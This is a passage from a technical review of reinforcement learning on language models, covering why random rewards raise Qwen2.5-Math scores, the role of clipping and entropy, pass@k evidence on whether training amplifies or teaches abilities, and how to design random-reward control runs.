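| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepScaleR | yes | gains comparable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's |
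| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | past AIME | yes | steady early gains |
| QwQ-32B | past AIME | yes | steady early gains |

Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B also improved at first, from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Around step 150 its gradients exploded, meaning the updates became large enough to damage the model, and accuracy dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the purpose of clipping is to keep training stable, which matters more for models that write long solutions.

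The success of a Llama model matters because spurious rewards had either had little effect on the Llama models in the original experiments or made them worse. Extra training on R1's solutions gave this model strong mathematical habits, and it then responded to random rewards much as Qwen did. This fits Lambert's view that the outcome depends more on a model's habits than on its family.

Comparing easy and hard training data is also useful because the model stays the same. A coin-flip reward does not depend on a problem's difficulty, so the problems can affect the outcome only through the model's responses to them. On hard problems, more of those responses contain wrong methods, which random updates may strengthen instead of correct ones.

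Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B provide weak evidence for that. They describe Llama and QwQ in their appendix as families with no reported contamination, but they say in the main text that the base and teacher models of R1-Distill-Llama-8B both show contamination on MATH-500. QwQ-32B is a Qwen model, and the Fudan team found that several other Qwen models could recite parts of MATH-500.

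The response limit could also have inflated the gains. A reasoning model scores zero on a problem if it reaches 8,192 tokens before boxing an answer, so a change that only shortened its solutions would raise its score.

### How much signal a coin flip destroys

To explain why strong models benefit, Chen and colleagues count how much of the correct training signal random rewards destroy. They call this reward misalignment. Take a group of $G$ responses, of which $n_c$ are correct. A perfect checker gives each correct response a reward of 1, and the group's mean reward is $n_c/G$. Adding up how far the correct responses lie above that mean gives

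$$S_{\text{ideal}}=n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

With coin flips, some correct responses receive 0 and some wrong ones receive 1. The same sum over the correct responses then takes a random value $S$, and the damage is $\Delta=S_{\text{ideal}}-S$. Its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \text{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

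| Correct responses | Expected damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 3.44 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

A model that gets 14 of 16 responses right loses less than half as much signal as one that gets eight right, and the amount it loses varies less. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why stronger models improved more often and why training was smoother when accuracy was close to 70% than when it was around 50%.

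But the formula is symmetric, so it predicts the same small amount of damage for a model with only two correct responses as for one with 14. It therefore predicts stable training for very weak models, while Chen and colleagues report that weaker models become unstable on harder data. The predicted difference between 50% and 70% accuracy is also small, because going from eight correct responses to 11 reduces the standard deviation by only 7%.

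The paper adds a second result to separate strong models from weak ones. When most responses are correct, most reward errors are correct responses that go unrewarded. With eight correct responses out of 16, the wrongly rewarded responses outnumber the wrongly unrewarded ones in 40% of cases. With 14 correct, this happens in fewer than one case in 3,000. This follows from the counts alone, since a group with two wrong responses can have at most two wrongly rewarded ones.

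A more basic problem is that the mathematical model measures what random rewards take away but includes nothing that would raise accuracy. The expected damage equals $S_{\text{ideal}}$ for every value of $n_c$, so random rewards remove the entire signal on average, whether the language model is strong or weak. The strong model loses less because its signal is smaller to begin with. With 14 correct responses, even a perfect checker would have provided a total of only 1.75. The analysis could therefore explain why a strong model is harder to damage, but not why it gets better.

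Random updates might still raise accuracy indirectly, because they can raise entropy. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that this effect would lower the accuracy of strong models. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.2, moving the logit of success up or down by 1 gives an average probability of 0.24, but if it starts at 0.8, the average falls to 0.76. The noise pulls success rates towards one half, so it would help most on problems the model usually fails.

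### Why the two teams might disagree

The two teams may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the results of unclipped training vary widely with the seed, and both saw successful runs end near 70%. They disagree about whether clipped training reliably improves the model, and several differences in method could have contributed to that disagreement.

Chen and colleagues point to the prompt. They say the original experiment left out Qwen's usual instruction to box the final answer, while theirs included it. However, the default Qwen2.5-Math prompt in the June preprint does ask for a boxed answer. The wording or position of the request may still have differed, and those details matter for a model this sensitive to its prompt.

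The batch sizes may also have differed. Chen and colleagues report a batch size of 128, which they regard as the original setting. In the June preprint, however, a full batch contains 64 problems, and 128 is the number of rollouts in a mini-batch. If the new runs used 128 problems per batch, they had twice as many rollouts per batch. They may also have had a different number of updates before the model sampled again, which would affect how often clipping acts.

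Chen and colleagues trained with verl, a public library for reinforcement learning. These libraries differ in details like how they average the objective over tokens, so the same learning rate can produce updates of different sizes.

Chance is another possible reason, since with six runs per condition even a noticeable difference can be accidental. Suppose five of six unclipped runs improved and only three of six clipped ones did. If clipping made no difference and eight of the twelve runs were going to improve anyway, a split at least that favorable to unclipped training would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

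Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that random rewards with GRPO could improve or harm the model depending on the seed. But their experiment does not settle the disagreement because, according to Chen and colleagues, it used a learning rate one-fifth as large, half the batch size, a different training set and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. A decisive test would run both versions in the same software, with the same prompt and number of updates, and with many more seeds.

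### Work on the clip limits in 2026

Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in both their February 2026 revision and their International Conference on Machine Learning paper. They do not mention the conflicting ablation in either abstract. Two papers at major peer-reviewed conferences in 2026 therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether clipping causes the gains.

Separate work by Park and colleagues strengthens the evidence for the effect on entropy. They varied the two clip limits independently under random rewards and found that tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, while tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell, even when they added a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Entropy stayed roughly constant when they trained a model with freshly initialized weights, whose predictions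 were close to uniform. This fits their argument that the change in entropy depends on uneven predictions.

They also checked the effect in a real model with a standard optimizer, which their theory does not cover. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one ordinary update and made four identical copies, including the optimizer's internal state. Each copy then received the same second update with a different clipping rule:

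| Clipping in the second update | Entropy compared with no clipping |
|---|---|
| lower limit only | +0.00054 |
| upper limit only | −0.00157 |
| both limits | −0.00094 |

The last row follows from the separate effects that Park and colleagues report. The changes are small, but they come from a single update, and a training run contains thousands. This is stronger evidence about clipping than a comparison of whole runs, because the copies differed only in clipping. It concerns only entropy, so it doesn't settle the dispute about accuracy.

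Park and colleagues found that, with correct rewards, entropy affected the variety of a model's solutions more than its single-attempt accuracy. Removing the upper limit raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average pass@32 on four math tests from 53.5% to 58.5%. Its average accuracy over 32 attempts was almost unchanged, at 38.2% compared with 38.0%. Across a separate set of 15 clip settings tested on school word problems, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that entropy alone does not determine performance.

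Chen, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use clipping to control entropy in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. They identify which ranges of the probability ratio raise or lower entropy, then adjust the clip limits during training. They tested schedules that raise entropy before lowering it, or let it oscillate as it declines, and report better results on several benchmarks. If no single direction of change is best throughout training, a steady fall in entropy is unlikely to explain much of the gain from random rewards.

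Some evidence also suggests that clipping helps when rewards are noisy but still informative. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes experiments by El Mansouri in which random reward errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points when training did not use clipping. In a short follow-up, restoring clipping raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points. This supports the view that clipping protects a model from bad updates, but the rewards in that experiment still favored correct answers, so the improvement need not have come from clipping alone.

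## What the finding shows about reasoning learned by reinforcement

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raise Qwen2.5-Math's scores, but training with random rewards is a useful control for ordinary training. A model trained with correct rewards may start checking its work more often because checking led to rewarded answers. Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so they can't favor checking for that reason. If checking increases just as much under random rewards, with the same model and settings, then its increase under correct rewards is no evidence that the reward selected it.

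This inference is narrow. The reward may still have selected the behavior in the correct-reward run, while drift produced the same growth in the random-reward run. Growth alone isn't enough to distinguish selection from drift in the correct-reward run. The comparison also doesn't show that the behavior is useless, since it could raise accuracy regardless of how it became common.

### Code, longer answers and self-checking

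Researchers have already compared code-style reasoning under different rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code use rose early in training under correct rewards, but it rose just as fast under format rewards and also rose, more slowly, under random rewards, so the early rise is no evidence of selection. The later fall in code use under correct rewards is better evidence, because code use did not fall under random rewards.

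No published study appears to have counted how often models check their own work when trained with random rewards. Studies of random rewards have mostly tracked accuracy, code use and entropy, so the effect on answer length is also largely unknown.

If answers grew longer under correct rewards but not under random ones, we could conclude that the correct rewards caused the growth, but not that longer answers were better. The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so it penalizes each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 100-token answer. Correct rewards can therefore make answers longer even if the extra length doesn't help. Under random rewards this effect averages out, because the advantage is unrelated to length.

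Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, traced self-checking to the model before reinforcement learning, but they used only correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps of PPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

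The team used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the answers: verification, backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. The team then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits. After this priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when trained with the same reinforcement learning. Priming with wrong solutions worked equally well, while priming with empty or placeholder reasoning left Llama at 30–35% accuracy.

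Llama therefore needed the habits beforehand, but it didn't need correct examples of them. The reward may still have determined which habits training amplified. When priming had installed all four, training made verification and backtracking more common and the other two rarer. Training the primed Llama on random rewards would test whether the same two habits become more common without a correctness signal. That test would need to measure checking carefully. Late in training, Qwen stopped announcing its checks and tried combinations until one worked, so a count of phrases like "let's verify" could fall while the checking continued.

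### Why 21.4 out of 29.1 is not a share

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The first gain is 74% of the second, but that percentage would measure how much of the gain from ordinary training is amplification only if the correct-reward run made all the same improvements as the random-reward run and then added more.

The totals don't show whether correct and random rewards fixed the same problems. The untrained model failed on 253 of the 500 problems. If neither run lost any problem the model had already solved, correct rewards fixed about 146 of those failures and random rewards about 107. These add up to 253, so the two runs could have fixed entirely different problems, or the 107 could all be among the 146. The overlap is probably large, since the easiest failures to fix are likely to be the same in both runs,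 but measuring it would require problem-by-problem results.

Two training runs can also correct a model's answer to the same problem in different ways. At step 150, problems on which the model had switched from plain language to code accounted for 82% of the performance gain under random rewards and 25% under correct ones.

The gains from random rewards and from prompt changes add up to more than 100% if they are treated as shares of the gain from correct rewards. Adding placeholder Latin to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, or 67% of the gain from correct rewards. Training with random rewards produced 74% of that gain, so the two shares total about 140%.

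The contribution of amplification could be above or below 74%. It would be higher if correct rewards strengthen useful behaviors the model already had that random rewards miss. If random rewards strengthen a behavior that correct rewards later replace, as seems to have happened with code, the contribution would be lower.

### Evidence that training mostly amplifies

One way to test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that another project had trained with rewards for correct answers. Both models in each pair received the same prompt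 and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

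A test with two problems shows how average pass@1 can rise while average pass@256 falls. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 40% of its attempts and the second in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%. GRPO does little to prevent the loss on the second problem. With eight rollouts per problem, as in the team's runs, a success rate of 2% produces no correct answer in 85% of groups. Every advantage in those groups is zero, while updates from other problems keep changing the weights.

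With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar for programming problems, where a lucky guess would have to pass every unit test.

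The team also reports that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this comparison covers only two AIME problems. Lower entropy explains part of the narrowing. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model did slightly better but still fell behind the base model at large k. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every k, so the test can detect new abilities that training adds.

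Later work on small runs mostly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, though formatting had a much larger effect. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems when given 64 attempts.

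*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies of where in a response reinforcement learning changes the model's output. The base model wrote most of the solution, and researchers substituted the trained model's tokens at a few points where the next step was uncertain. This recovered most of the trained model's accuracy, so the base model could apparently carry out the rest of the solution once it was given those key steps.

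Pass@k comparisons can't establish that a problem was beyond the base model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. But a language model gives every token some probability, so unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, any answer would eventually appear. In practice, "beyond the base model" has to mean that the base model doesn't solve the problem within some number of attempts that researchers choose.

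#### Habits with a known source

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognizable formats:

| Dataset | Problems with solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Python code |
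| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | code in a different style |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | natural language |

The team then trained the models with correct rewards on GSM8K. Across the mixtures, one format took over and the others nearly disappeared. In a 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three, the TinyGSM format took over within one pass through the training problems, which was also when accuracy rose fastest. Pass@64 declined towards the end. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, some natural-language answers survived, pass@64 held steady and pass@1 was about the same.

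The format that came to dominate during training was usually the most accurate one, even if it was not the most common at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but after training TinyGSM was more common, so the reward evidently affected which format grew. But correct rewards can also amplify a less accurate format. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, that format became dominant even though TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and the final score was lower.

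These models would be a good test of the clipping explanation. If clipping favors whatever is already common, random rewards should push the first model towards its 62% format, which is the opposite of what correct rewards did.

#### The same rewards for two learners

*Probe with Participation Trophies* reports an experiment that separates a model's existing abilities from the quality of its rollouts. It uses two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of the main pretraining phase and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each version generated a fixed set of responses, a coin flip assigned the rewards, and both versions then trained on both sets. The table gives average gains over 16 runs of 500 updates:

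| Source of the responses | Gain of the earlier version | Gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from identical responses and rewards. In Chen and colleagues' account, strong models benefit because fewer of their wrong responses receive rewards by chance. That can't explain a difference between models trained on the same responses, but it may help explain why the later version's responses were better training material for both. The effect of random rewards therefore seems to depend on the learner as well as on the text it trains on.

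### Evidence that the reward can teach

Amplification can depend on whether the reward is correct. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one of 50 attempts, correct rewards raise this to 40 of 50, and random rewards leave it unchanged. The improvement would count as amplification in a pass@k comparison, because the base model could already solve the problem sometimes, even though it required correct rewards. Yue and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a large role for correct rewards.

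The clearest evidence for this role comes from problems that a model has not seen. Correct rewards clearly outperformed random ones on the newly generated arithmetic in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and on the word problems given to OLMo 2 near the end of its main pretraining phase. Neither result shows that the models acquired a new ability.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that training for much longer can uncover strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. This could be consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings if most of the runs they examined stopped too early. But they saw pass@256 fall as their own run progressed, so more steps alone may not be enough.

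#### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested under controlled conditions whether reinforcement learning could teach a model a new skill. They first taught the model a set of string functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. For example, reversing "abc" and then repeating the first letter of the result gives "ccba". The model learned combinations it had not seen and could then handle longer chains than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the text of the same data produced none of these results.

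Whether the model learned to combine functions depended on the type of training problem. In their blog post on the experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to combine them. They also argue that earlier pass@k results hold only for tasks that the base model can already solve reasonably often, where a new skill would be hard to observe.

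This helps explain an apparently contradictory result in *OMEGA* (2025), where models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that needed both. The training excluded combined problems, so the failure agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found for single functions. *OMEGA* also reports accuracy near zero on most problems that call for a new kind of strategy, which is a harder test than combining familiar steps.

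*Composition-RL* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary math problems by linking two of them, so that the answer to the first becomes an input to the second. The models then took a test of three linked problems:

| Model size | Accuracy after training on single problems | Accuracy after training on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

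The gains are large at every size. They show that the models could extend a skill from two steps to three, but these models could already solve many of the linked problems without the special training.

Other work suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability to combine skills only if the model already has some of that ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without them, performance didn't improve, even though the model had the individual skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained models, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, to write programs for visual puzzles. After fine-tuning had taught the models to combine skills, reinforcement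 learning preserved that ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

Yuan and colleagues' model may also have had some ability to combine functions before reinforcement learning, since a general-purpose language model has probably been trained on ordinary code with many nested function calls. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and Anand also used general-purpose models.

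Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. They found that trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from training, though some shapes remained difficult throughout. Pass@k would not reveal this pattern because it measures only whether answers are correct, not how the model built them.

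A model's earlier training also affects the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper hypothesizes that amplification dominates when the model has already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show the reversal that Yue and colleagues observed.

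### A random-reward run as a control

*Probe with Participation Trophies* gives a formal reason for the control that Shao and colleagues recommend. If the reward is a coin flip independent of the prompt, the response and everything earlier in training, changing the answer key would not change the distribution of possible training runs. Any average gain must therefore come from the model, the prompts or the algorithm.

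To keep this guarantee, researchers should fix the number of steps in advance and report the average over all runs.

#### What to hold fixed

The two runs should use the same starting checkpoint, prompts, problem order, number of rollouts, response limit, learning rate, clip limits and number of gradient steps. Both should also use the same test settings, including the answer checker.

A fair coin differs from a correct reward in how often it produces a training signal. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 responses are correct in 44% of groups, and those groups have no effect on training. With a fair coin, almost every group has mixed rewards. A closer control would shuffle the correct rewards among the responses to each problem, which would preserve the number of rewards and the size of the advantages. The answer key would still influence which problems produce updates, but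 not which responses training favors.

Researchers can also randomize only the part of a reward they want to test. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes software agents trained with an ordinary checker and an extra reward based on comparisons of their behavior. Average accuracy was 31.0% with the checker alone and 33.2% with the extra reward for failed attempts. Random extra rewards in the same range gave 30.9%, so adding noise did not reproduce the gain. These differences are small, so confidence in the result depends on the number of runs.

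#### How many runs

If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the number of runs needed in each condition to detect a difference $d$ is roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The final scores for correct and random rewards in the original experiment differed by 7.7 points. Detecting that difference would take about seven runs per condition if $s$ is 5 points and 27 if it is 10. At the OLMo 2 checkpoint where random rewards worked best, however, the split between successful and unsuccessful runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, so detecting even a 20-point difference there would take about 36 runs per condition.

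#### Which models and tests

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is useful to include in a random-reward control because random rewards have often raised its score. If its score doesn't rise, the setup may be faulty, although some careful replications also had runs without gains. The other models should come from different families and improve under correct rewards. At least one test should use newly generated problems of the same kind as the training problems.

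A comparison with the untrained model is just as important. Chandak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training but can be hard to beat. When Wang and colleagues gave untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B their single training problem as a worked example, its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, more than most random-reward runs achieve.

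With enough runs, the possible outcomes would support different conclusions:

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises only with correct rewards | The gain depends on the reward being informative, though it may still consist of making old behaviors more frequent |
| Accuracy rises equally with both | There is no evidence that correctness contributed on this model and test |
| Accuracy rises with both, but more with correct rewards | An informative reward adds something, but the ratio of the gains is not a share |
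| Accuracy rises with neither | The setup cannot distinguish the explanations |
| A behavior grows equally with both, but accuracy rises more with correct rewards | The growth of that behavior does not explain the difference in accuracy |
| A behavior grows only with correct rewards | The reward probably selected it, or selected something that accompanies it |

A random-reward control would also strengthen the experiments on combined skills. If a model trained on linked problems learned to solve longer chains even with random rewards, exposure to the prompts and practice at answering them could explain the new skill. If it learned to do so only with correct rewards, the case for reward-directed learning would be much stronger.

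### What small open models leave open

Most of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and many lasted only a few hundred steps. Lambert expects larger runs to teach new behavior. In Interconnects, he cites the way o3 carries out searches, which developers could hardly have written by hand. But his evidence comes from a finished product, and without the training data, outsiders can't tell which stage of training produced the behavior.

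Correct rewards may well matter more in longer runs, which give a model more chances to find a rare success and build on it. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually surpass its base model, and they suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new kinds of experience.

*KARL* (2026) reports such a case. Its researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. They conclude that training went beyond amplification, but testing that conclusion requires more attempts from the base model. For example, if training raised the success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, the trained model would solve it within two attempts 84% of the time. The base model could already solve the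 same problem, but would do so within 16 attempts only 56% of the time.

Amplification could also increase with scale, if larger models retain more from pretraining for a reward to bring out. Scale may also change which behavior is amplified. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained models of two sizes on the same mixture, reinforcement learning led the smaller one to produce mostly code and the larger one mostly natural language, although natural language had been the larger model's least common format before reinforcement learning. If a sevenfold increase in size can change the favored format, results from a 7-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to a model many times larger. There appears to be no published random-reward control for a frontier-scale training run.
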